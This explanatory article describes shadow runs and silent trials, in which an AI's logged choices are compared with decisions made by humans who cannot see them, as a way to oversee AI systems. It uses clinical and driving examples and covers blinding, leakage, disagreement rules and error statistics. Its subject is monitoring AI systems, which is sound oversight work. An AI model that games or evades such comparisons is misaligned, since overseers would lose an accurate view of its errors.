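# Comparing an AI's proposed actions with what people actually did, as a way to oversee AI

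## What a shadow run is and what disagreement can reveal

In a shadow run, an AI system records what it would do on live cases while people make the real decisions without seeing its output. Organisations use shadow runs to find out how an AI would behave before they let it act. Engineers usually call this shadow mode, and hospitals call it a silent trial.

Suppose a doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, for a patient with a chest infection. An AI working from the same record would have prescribed doxycycline, an antibiotic from a different family, because an old letter in the file mentions a penicillin allergy. The AI's choice goes into a log that the doctor never opens, and the patient goes home with amoxicillin. A week later, a third clinician compares the log with the prescription, sees that they differ, and reads the file. Perhaps the doctor overlooked a real allergy.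 Perhaps a later test ruled out the allergy and the patient is pregnant. Doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, so in that case the AI was wrong. Or perhaps there is no allergy and no pregnancy, and either drug would have been suitable.

Such a mismatch is called a disagreement, which means that the AI's proposed action differs from the human's actual action under a rule the organisers fixed in advance. The third clinician's work is adjudication, a further review to decide whether the AI, the human, both or neither acted correctly. The method is attractive mostly because it adds little work. Staff have to decide these cases anyway, so each decision also serves as a second opinion on the AI, and reviewers can spend their time on the cases where the AI and the human differ.

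### How it differs from approval and advice

In a shadow run, the doctor doesn't see the AI's answer before prescribing, and so prescribes what they would have without the AI. In two more familiar arrangements, the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding. Under approval, the AI drafts the prescription and the doctor signs it or sends it back. Under advice, the doctor reads the AI's suggestion and then writes their own prescription.

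Judging a proposed drug is also easier for the doctor than choosing one. Doxycycline is sensible for many chest infections, so a doctor who only has to approve or reject it will probably approve it, and may never consider what they would have chosen unprompted.

The engineering version is a little simpler than the medical one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, makes shadow mode the fourth of six steps. It comes after tests on stored scenarios, in simulators and on a digital copy of the real system, and before a limited release. The new system logs what it would have done while the existing controller stays in charge. That controller is often another program, which behaves consistently. People forget things and differ from their colleagues, so a disagreement between an AI and a person is harder to interpret.

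### Why the human must not see the AI's answer

A doctor who has seen the AI's answer is no longer an independent check on it. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could see ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic accuracy of 73.3% in the group with planted errors and 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

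Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the drop would probably be different in a working clinic.

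When a doctor copies the AI's mistake, the two actions match, so nobody reviews the case. An error that the AI would have made alone becomes a joint error, in which the AI and the human are both wrong.

In Kenya, 16 primary care clinics let staff ask a language model for feedback on their notes during a visit. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses, and 67 of those appeared, wholly or partly, in the clinician's final record. Comparing the final records with the AI's output could have missed many of the 67, because by then the two agreed. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result, and the AI also helped clinicians reduce or remove risks in 118 encounters. The advice may well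 be good for patients, but clinicians who have seen it no longer provide an independent standard for judging the AI.

An AI's suggestion can sway people even when nobody is clearly wrong. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. For the same patients, doctors who saw an AI's suggested dose set fluid rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw no suggestion. Showing doctors their peers' doses had no statistically clear effect. Years of experience made almost no difference to how closely doctors followed the AI.

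One result from real consultations suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without an AI chatbot's help, and a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the test looked for a systematic difference across all the notes, so it would probably miss a handful of copied errors. The experiments with planted errors are more direct evidence of whether a doctor would catch an AI's mistake.

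The organisers also have to keep the doctor's answer away from the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first without and then with a clinician's reasoning. Although the models were told to do their own analysis, the share of runs in which the AI and the clinician agreed on at least three diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the reasoning was included. When that reasoning left out the true diagnosis, 14 of the 21 configurations became significantly less likely to include it. These models are no longer the newest, and some were much harder to sway than others. Still, if an AI reads the doctor's note before logging its own choice, its agreement with the doctor is weak evidence that either was right.

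The AI and the doctor are not fully independent even when neither sees the other's answer. The AI in the sepsis experiment learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, which include what doctors did. An AI trained that way could reproduce some of the doctors' bad habits. The AI and the doctor also work from the same file, and if the letter about the allergy never reached that file, both are likely to prescribe the penicillin.

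### The possible results for one case

The table sets out what can happen in a single case, using the chest infection again.

| Result | Example | Does comparison flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, same action | No allergy; both choose amoxicillin | No |
| Both reasonable, different actions (acceptable variation) | No allergy; the doctor chooses amoxicillin, the AI doxycycline | Yes |
| Only the AI wrong | No allergy, but the patient is pregnant; the AI chooses doxycycline, the doctor amoxicillin | Yes |
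| Only the human wrong | The allergy is real; the doctor chooses amoxicillin, the AI doxycycline | Yes |
| Both wrong, different mistakes (joint error) | The patient has heart failure and no infection; each chooses a different antibiotic | Yes |
| Both wrong, same mistake (joint error) | The allergy is real; both choose amoxicillin | No |

If only one of the AI and the human is wrong, their actions must differ. Comparing their actions therefore flags every AI error that the human did not also make, provided the rule for disagreement is fine enough to register the difference. A rule that compares only drug names, for example, will miss a tenfold overdose. The comparison flags human errors in the same way, and a flag does not show whose error it is.

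A shadow run also flags cases that contain no error. Nagendran and colleagues describe sepsis treatment as a field with wide variation in practice and no clear best answer, despite decades of research and international guidelines. A shadow run on sepsis dosing could therefore give reviewers a long list of disagreements they cannot resolve. Expert pathologists reading the same slide also often disagree. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests establishing a reference answer through a consensus of several experts, extra laboratory tests or, where the data exist, what later happened to the patient. All of these require more resources than asking one colleague for an opinion.

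When the AI and the human make the same mistake, their actions match, so the comparison doesn't flag the case. How common this is depends on how often each of them goes wrong and whether they go wrong on the same cases. To find these errors, reviewers also have to read an agreement sample, a random selection of cases in which the AI and the human agreed.

The adjudicator may go easier on a colleague than on a machine, or the reverse. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* shows one way to avoid this. Ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits, and for each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders. They did not know whether the list came from one of two AI models or from the clinicians who had treated the patient. They marked every item they disagreed with and anything they thought was missing. The human's decision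 then gets the same scrutiny as the AI's, which matters if the overseer wants to know which of the two was wrong.

### From cars to hospitals

In September 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained how the company planned to use the idea on public roads to teach its cars to brake on radar alone. Metal reflects radar so strongly that a soda can may look like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign can look like something in the car's path. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprinted the explanation, which said that at first the car would take no action and would "silently compare when it would have braked to the driver action". If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake gently on radar.

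This scheme hardly needed an adjudicator, because a driver who did not brake and did not crash had shown within seconds that braking was unnecessary. But the list dealt with only one kind of AI error, braking unnecessarily. In medicine, outcomes seldom resolve a disagreement so quickly, since a patient may recover on the wrong drug or get worse on the right one.

A month later, Tesla extended the plan to full self-driving. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that new cars would run the software in the background and log when it might have prevented or caused a crash. Musk hoped the figures would one day persuade regulators. These effects are harder to show than a false braking event, because an accident the software would have caused never happened and somebody has to infer it from the log.

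In a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in the background, in shadow mode. This let it compare those features with "how drivers actually drive". Tesla also reported that it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2017, so it had no "disengagements" (occasions when a car drops out of autonomous mode) to declare under the state's testing programme.

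Anna Goldenberg of The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto was an early advocate of silent trials in medicine. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist who worked with her there, credits her with being the first to publicise their importance. *The silent trial* shows why hospitals run them, using the example of a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. In development the model had an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.50 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, which used new patients and hid the predictions from clinicians, the AUC was 0.50. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between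 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

McCradden now leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that is developing guidance for silent trials. The group argues that hospitals often lack evidence of how a tool performs on their own patients and systems, and that a silent trial can supply it without affecting anyone's care (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, 2025). A silent trial also lets a hospital choose the tool's alert thresholds and find out whether the tool fits its routines. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, McCradden calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard", where a hospital can bury tools that do not work before spending more on them. She would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines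 for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

Current practice falls short of that ambition. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University and published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, searched three databases for work published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 891 articles found, 75 were judged to describe a silent trial. These differed widely in what the exercise was called, why it was done and what was reported. Nearly all gave technical scores such as the AUC, but "far fewer" checked the AI's outputs against the clinical truth on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. There were no formal guidelines for running such trials.

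The missing checks matter a good deal when a shadow run is used for oversight, because a score like the AUC needs an answer key. If the key is what the hospital's staff wrote down, a high score means that the AI agrees with the staff, including on the cases that the staff got wrong. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider field of testing and monitoring after development, found only 18 studies that met its criteria and called the evidence from this in-between phase "conceptually unsettled". Even a well-run silent trial cannot directly establish whether an AI saves pathologists time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, because nobody has used the output yet.

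## Setting up the run and defining a disagreement

The organisers of a shadow run make most of the important choices before the first case arrives. They choose which decision to study, settle on one version of the AI, and make sure it receives only what the human knew at the time. They also arrange to record when the human and the AI each chose, keep the AI's output away from staff, and write down what will count as a disagreement. A mistake in any of these steps can create disagreements that don't reflect a difference in judgement, or hide ones that do.

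Two early designs from The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, both from 2022, show the steps in practice. They use small specialised models rather than the language models that hospitals test now. The hydronephrosis trial described in *The silent trial* tested a model that read kidney ultrasound images and predicted which children would need surgery. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a six-month trial in intensive care. Its model estimates, minute by minute, the risk that a critically ill child will get worse. The paper gives no results.

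### Choosing the decision and freezing the AI

The decision should be one that staff already make and that gets recorded. Hospital records show whether a patient had surgery, but they often don't show that a doctor sensed a child was in danger. The intensive-care model had learned from records of cardiopulmonary arrest, when the heart and breathing stop, as a stand-in for any worsening of a child's condition. But if a doctor notices the danger and prevents the arrest, the record shows no arrest, and the model's correct warning looks like a false alarm. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore planned to have clinicians enter their own estimate of each child's risk, so that the record would include a judgement they were already making.

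A study can easily test a related question instead of the intended one. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Each produced a list of possible diagnoses, and o1's lists were better. But as the researchers acknowledge, decisions in an emergency department are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. When the work later appeared in *Science*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey similarly objected, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the press release had described "emergency room decisions" when the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. A hospital that wants to know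 whether an AI would send the right patients home should compare it with staff on that decision.

The decision also has to come up often enough. The intensive-care unit in Toronto has 42 beds and admits about 200 patients a month, so six months could yield up to 1,200 patients and some chance of seeing rare events. Organisers should also decide what counts as one case. The second round of the hydronephrosis trial included 711 observations from 202 patients, and the researchers treated repeat scans of the same kidney as independent. If a shadow run counted cases that way, a difference between the AI and the surgeon over one child could count as several disagreements.

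Then the organisers fix the version of the AI for the whole run. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, the results cover two different systems, and there may not be enough cases for either. Brodeur and colleagues give the dated version of one of the models they tested, "o1-preview-2024-09-12", so readers can tell which one it was. Another option is to run a downloaded model on the hospital's own computers, where no supplier can change it. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) used two small models of this kind in its study of cancer meetings.

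The freeze should also cover everything around the model, including the instructions it receives, the score at which it raises an alert, and the steps that prepare its data. In the hydronephrosis trial, the model failed on new patients mostly because of the image file format. It had been trained on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, but telling the model each child's age and which kidney was affected raised the AUC only from 0.50 to 0.51. When they also saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. With the format change alone, it was 0.84.

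Such a fault is a good reason to change the AI, but the changed version needs a new run. The Toronto team retrained the model with the data from the first round and tested it on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, likewise recommends a silent evaluation of a "locked model" before the model influences anyone's care.

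### Giving the AI only what the human knew

Even a run on live cases can give the AI the benefit of hindsight. It's often convenient to process the day's cases overnight, and by then the file may hold test results and notes that the doctor did not have at ten in the morning.

The Boston emergency study suggests how much a few more hours of information can improve a diagnosis. The researchers cut each patient's record at three points: the nurse's first assessment, the emergency physician's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point they gave the AI and two physicians the same information. At the first assessment, o1 listed the correct or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% for the better of the two physicians. By admission, the figures were 79.7% and 75.9%. o1 was ahead at every stage, but the physician with the admission record did better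 than o1 with only the nurse's notes. If only one side had been given the later record, the difference in their results would mostly have reflected the extra information.

Some later entries practically contain the answer. Hospitals assign diagnostic codes for billing and finalise them only after a patient leaves. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three simple models to predict which patients would die in hospital from these codes alone. All three reached an AUC of about 0.97. The most informative codes included brain death and palliative care, which no doctor could have used for a prediction on the first day. The researchers then reviewed 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict events during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 had included codes from that stay, despite a warning against this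 in the databases' own documentation.

Notes leak in a similar way, because a note about a family meeting or a move to comfort care shows that doctors have already decided something. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on AI that reads intensive-care notes, proposes a strict rule that a prediction may use only notes verified as written before the time of the prediction. It also recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay, and again without the last 48, but warns that this discards part of the period when a useful signal is most likely.

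The date on an entry doesn't always show when the information became available. A marker for conditions "present on admission" sounds like early information, but hospital staff add it after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues advise fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using the time the computer system stored each item. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly recommends reconstructing and freezing whatever was visible at the moment of the query.

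Even information from the right time can reveal the human's decision. A widely used American model, made by the records company Epic, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 using all the model's predictions up to discharge, 0.62 using only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, using only those from before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. In about 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

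In a shadow run, a model could agree with the doctors because it was following them. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order enters the record, and the AI then proposes treatment for sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, show how much doctors' orders reveal. They trained models on administrative data alone, including charges from the first day in hospital, and predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that had the full medical record. The safest cut-off for the AI's information is therefore just before the first order that reflects the decision under study, even if the doctor doesn't write down a diagnosis until hours later.

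The opposite problem is harder to fix, because the human may know something that never reaches the record. If the patient with the chest infection tells the doctor that she is pregnant, and the doctor prescribes amoxicillin without noting why, the AI's choice of doxycycline looks like a difference of medical opinion, when in fact the AI didn't know about the pregnancy. In intensive care, the Toronto model receives ten signals, such as heart rate and oxygen level, while a clinician at the bedside can look at the child. Surgery for hydronephrosis also depends partly on what the family wants, which no ultrasound image shows. The same problem occurs in offices. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for smaller companies, lists missing data and "hidden employee correction work" among the things a shadow run reveals.

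Organisers can respond by giving the AI and the humans exactly the same file, as the Boston researchers did, but then the humans are no longer the people who treated the patient, and their answers don't show what anyone actually did. Or organisers can keep the real decision and ask for the reason behind it. Under the intensive-care plan, clinicians can add a short written explanation, so that the researchers can identify which complications the model tends to miss. I expect busy staff to skip this box often, so a few fixed options ("the patient told me", "I saw it on examination") may work better than free text.

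### Recording the time and hiding the output

The AI's choice and the human's choice both need a time stamp, because the right answer can change within the hour. If the AI proposes fluids at ten o'clock and the doctor withholds them at two, after a new blood test, the two haven't necessarily disagreed. The organisers have to pair each human decision with the AI's last output before it. They also have to allow for technical delays. In a test of the Toronto system, half of the readings took under five seconds to pass through, but one in ten took more than about 64 seconds.

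The human's time stamp is often less reliable than the AI's, since a doctor may decide at the bedside and type the order an hour later. To address this, Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to give each bed its own QR code, which the clinician must scan before entering a risk estimate. The scan shows that the clinician was with the patient and ties the estimate to a specific time.

The simplest way to hide the output from the clinicians is to have a separate team keep it. In the hydronephrosis trial, a research team recorded the predictions while the clinical team treated the children as usual. The output should also stay out of the medical record, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) advises. Otherwise a doctor could come across it later, or the AI could when it next reads the file.

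The intensive-care plan is less strict. Its evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients' care while they take part. Each trainee first enters an estimate, then uncovers the model's risk curve, corrects its latest point if necessary and explains the correction. Only the first estimate can serve as the human side of a shadow run, though comparing it with the corrected one shows how much the model influences the trainees. The same trainee may return to the same child the next day, having already seen the model's earlier curve, so even the new first estimate is not fully independent.

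Some cases will have no output because a system failed or somebody left a question blank, and organisers need a rule for these too. Brodeur and colleagues gave the lowest score to three missing answers, two from a physician and one from o1. In a shadow run, counting missing outputs separately is usually better, because otherwise a missing output caused by a broken connection can be mistaken for a decision to do nothing.

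### What counts as a disagreement

Four kinds of rule cover most decisions. The examples in the table use the chest infection again.

| Rule | The AI and the doctor disagree if | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Anything differs, such as five days of amoxicillin against seven | Reviewers read many trivial cases |
| Equivalent actions | Their choices are not on the same list of interchangeable treatments | A careless list hides real errors |
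| Severity threshold | The difference could seriously affect the patient, such as going home against going to hospital | Somebody has to define "seriously" in advance |
| Numerical dose | The doses differ by more than a set amount or ratio | A safe margin for one drug is dangerous for another |

The disagreement rate can depend heavily on whether the AI's action must match the human's exactly or only be equivalent. In another part of their study, Brodeur and colleagues asked an earlier version of o1 which tests it would order in difficult published cases, and two physicians compared its plans with what the real doctors had done. They judged 87.5% of the plans correct. Another 11% would have been helpful, for instance by reaching the diagnosis through a different test, and 1.5% would have been unhelpful. The disagreement rate would therefore be 12.5% under exact matching, but only 1.5% if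 helpful alternatives counted as equivalent.

A list of equivalent treatments has to depend on the patient. If a hospital listed amoxicillin and doxycycline as equivalent for everyone, the comparison wouldn't flag a doctor who overlooked a penicillin allergy and prescribed amoxicillin, because the AI's proposal of doxycycline would count as a match. A better list would treat the two drugs as interchangeable only for patients with no recorded allergy and no pregnancy.

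For doses, a ratio often works better than a fixed amount, especially in children, whose doses depend on body weight. The organisers divide the larger dose by the smaller and flag the case if the result exceeds, say, 1.25. This rule allows 500 mg against 600 mg (a ratio of 1.2) but flags 500 mg against 5,000 mg. The ratio is undefined if either side gives none of the drug, so whether to give it should be a separate yes-or-no comparison. Some drugs also have a maximum safe dose, and the organisers should flag any difference that crosses it, however small.

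Written answers also complicate the comparison, because the same diagnosis can be worded differently. The Boston researchers used a language model to spell out abbreviations, turning "PE" into "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. A physician checked 100 of the converted lists and found one serious mistake, where the model had turned a list of diagnoses into a list of tests. An error like that would look like a disagreement between the AI and the doctor, even though the conversion caused it.

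The organisers should write all this down before they look at any results, or they may drift towards the rule that makes the AI look best or worst. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) shows that the choice of scale alone can change the result. The study compared ChatGPT with two intensive-care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply after a brain haemorrhage. ChatGPT gave percentages, and the specialists chose among four categories. In the planned analysis, ChatGPT met the study's standard for being no worse than the specialists in all three phases of care. When the researchers converted its percentages into the same four categories, it no longer met the standard in the first phase. Because they named the main analysis in advance, readers can at least tell which result was the intended test.

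### When 84% of cases disagree

A broad definition of disagreement can flag most of the cases in a run. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest scans from routine practice in Boston. The tool, which was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, had searched the scans for lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. In 546 scans (84%), the tool and the report differed on the number, size, type or location of the nodules. A senior chest radiologist reviewed those scans and disagreed with the original report in two.

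Someone using this method to find radiologists' mistakes would have had to read 546 scans to find two. Not all the other disagreements were tool errors that mattered, since in 206 of the scans the differences concerned only nodules or features that would not change the patient's care. The remaining 340, which the researchers classed as complete disagreements, involved "actionable" nodules, generally solid or partly solid ones of at least 6 mm. Even that group looks too broad, because two of the published examples of missed actionable nodules measured only 4 mm and 2 mm. The paper also sets no minimum difference in millimetres for a mismatch in size.

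A single margin for differences in size would not have been enough. For one hazy "ground-glass" nodule, the tool measured 8 mm and the radiologist 5 mm, and the researchers counted the difference as minor. For a solid nodule, the same measurements would have fallen on either side of the 6 mm threshold, which could have changed the patient's care.

The study was not a shadow run either, since the 18 radiologists could see the tool's output as they wrote their reports. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues point out that this may have made agreement look higher than it was. It could also help explain why the reviewer overturned so few reports. If the tool pointed out a nodule the radiologist had missed, the radiologist could have added it, and the final report would have matched the tool's output. Hiding the output from the radiologists might have revealed more than two human errors, though nobody can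 tell how many from these figures.

### Kappa, and how often people agree with each other

A raw agreement rate can mislead when most cases have the same answer. If doctors give antibiotics to nine patients in ten, an AI that prescribes them to nine in ten at random will match the doctors most of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares the agreement that occurred with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each answer:

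kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows two invented clinics with 100 patients each.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both prescribe | 43 | 83 |
| Neither prescribes | 43 | 3 |
| Only the AI prescribes | 7 | 7 |
| Only the doctor prescribes | 7 | 7 |
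| Observed agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |

In Clinic B, the AI and the doctor each prescribe for 90% of patients. By chance alone, both would prescribe in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and neither would in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree in 82%. The observed agreement of 86% is only slightly higher. In Clinic A, each prescribes for half of the patients, so chance agreement is 50% and the same 86% is far above chance.

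The same thing happens with real data. Two physicians who graded the diagnoses in the study by Brodeur and colleagues agreed on 120 of 143 cases, or 84%, and kappa was 0.66. On the test plans they agreed on 113 of 132, or 86%, but kappa was only 0.28, because nearly all the plans got the top grade. (Both kappas are weighted, which gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale.) Two careful judges can get a low kappa, so organisers should publish the four counts next to it to let readers see whether the answers were lopsided.

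Those figures describe agreement between two humans, which organisers should measure before they interpret any disagreement with the AI. Suppose two doctors each get a yes-or-no decision wrong in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree with each other in 18% of cases, since either one can be wrong while the other is right (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An AI that never made a mistake would still disagree with each doctor in 10% of cases. A disagreement rate of 15% between the AI and a doctor would therefore be lower than the rate between the two doctors.

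To get the benchmark, the organisers have a second doctor decide a random sample of the cases from the same information, without seeing the first doctor's answer or the AI's. They then compare the two doctors' answers using the same matching rule they use to compare the AI's answers with the first doctor's. The intensive-care plan already provides this benchmark, because the trainees' first estimates also show how much trainees differ from one another. Borrowing a figure from another task is risky because agreement can vary widely by task. In the Boston study, kappa between the physician graders ranged from 0.28 to 0.89 across the tasks they graded.

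A high rate of agreement between doctors is a limited benchmark, since they may share a mistaken habit. But if two doctors in the same department disagree on a decision, the AI's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence that anyone made an error.

### Checking in both directions

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, but a yes-or-no decision allows two kinds. The AI can choose yes where people chose no, or no where they chose yes. These reveal different errors, and some silent trials look at only one. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers compared the patients a model selected with those the clinic had identified. If reviewers then check only the patients the AI selected and the clinic passed over, they can find patients the clinic missed and false alarms by the AI, but not patients the AI missed.

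Before the second round of the hydronephrosis trial, for example, the clinicians chose an alert threshold intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would do particular harm. On the new patients, the model flagged 97% of the scans of kidneys that surgeons operated on and correctly did not flag 54% of the rest. Those percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Surgeons operated | Surgeons did not operate |
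|---|---|---|
| AI predicted obstruction | 73 | 293 |
| AI predicted no obstruction | 2 | 343 |

A reviewer who read only the cases that the AI flagged and the surgeons did not operate on would have about 293 scans to read. Some might show an obstruction that the surgeons overlooked. *The silent trial* could not show this, because it took surgery as the correct answer and so scored all 293 as errors by the AI. The reviewer would not see the two scans in the bottom left, where the AI may have missed an obstruction, the mistake the clinicians most wanted to avoid.

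Checking only the cases where people acted can be just as misleading. In the first round, before the researchers fixed the image format, the model predicted obstruction for every scan. A check limited to the 136 scans of kidneys that surgeons operated on would have found perfect agreement and missed the failure, which was visible only in the other 387 scans.

Many decisions have more than two possible answers. The direction of a disagreement is then usually whether the AI proposed more or less treatment than the clinician chose, such as a higher or lower dose, or admission to hospital rather than discharge with a prescription. Reviewers should read cases in both directions, and the organisers should report them separately. If one direction is very common and the other rare, as with the 293 scans in one direction and two in the other, a single random sample of disagreements would probably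 contain none of the rare cases. Reviewers can avoid this by reading every rare case and a sample of the common ones. The organisers should choose a threshold or sample to save reviewers' time only after they know how many cases fall in each direction.

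## The share of disagreements that are AI errors

The share of disagreements that are AI errors depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the doctor is wrong, and how often both are wrong about the same case. Organisers don't know these rates when a shadow run begins, but a calculation with assumed rates shows how much they can infer from the number of disagreements.

### The two-option case

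Take a decision with two options, exactly one of them right, such as whether a patient needs an antibiotic. Let a be the base rate of AI errors, meaning the share of all cases that the AI gets wrong. Let h be the same rate for the human, and let j be the rate of joint errors, where both are wrong. Since there is only one wrong option, an AI and a doctor who are both wrong have chosen the same thing, and they agree. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI alone is wrong in a − j of cases and the human alone in h − j, so the disagreement rate D is:

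D = (a − j) + (h − j) = a + h − 2j

The share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong is:

(a − j) ÷ D

And the share of the AI's errors that the comparison flags is:

(a − j) ÷ a

If few disagreements are AI errors, reviewers looking for those errors spend most of their time on disagreements with other causes. Reviewers also see only the errors that the comparison flags, so if it flags few of them, reviewers miss the rest however much time they have.

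Suppose a shadow run covers 10,000 cases, and the AI is wrong in 2% of them (200) and the doctors in 5% (500). If the errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to be wrong on cases the doctors got wrong, and j, the share of cases where both are wrong, is a × h = 0.1%, or 10 cases. The table compares this with a run in which j is 1%.

| | Independent errors (j = 0.1%) | More joint errors (j = 1%) |
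|---|---|---|
| Only the AI wrong | 190 | 100 |
| Only the human wrong | 490 | 400 |
| Disagreements | 680 | 500 |
| AI's share of disagreements | 28% | 20% |
| Both wrong, not flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Share of AI errors flagged | 95% | 50% |

The AI is equally accurate in both columns, but the comparison misses half of its errors in the second. An organiser who saw 500 disagreements instead of 680 might well mistake the second AI for a safer one, since it matches the staff more often.

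The human-only errors outnumber the AI-only errors by 300 in both columns. This difference is always h − a, because j cancels out. Reviewers who read only the disagreements and judge them all correctly can therefore learn which of the two is more accurate and by how much, but not how accurate either one is.

Real data follow the same pattern. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave paid online raters and language models 3,957 questions from tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as recognising an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. Groups of three raters, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Those two figures differ by 2.8 points, the same as the gap in accuracy. Both were wrong on another 22% of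 the questions, which nobody could have worked out from the disagreements alone.

### Estimating an unknown AI error rate

The number of joint errors can't be less than zero, and it can't exceed the errors of whichever side makes fewer. If the two error rates add up to less than 100%, the disagreement rate therefore has two limits:

|a − h| ≤ D ≤ a + h

The vertical bars mean the difference between a and h, regardless of which is larger. With a at 2% and h at 5%, disagreement must be between 3% and 7%. At 3%, the doctors also made all of the AI's mistakes, so all 300 disagreements are human errors.

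An organiser has the opposite problem, because D is known and a is not. Rearranging the limits gives:

|D − h| ≤ a ≤ D + h

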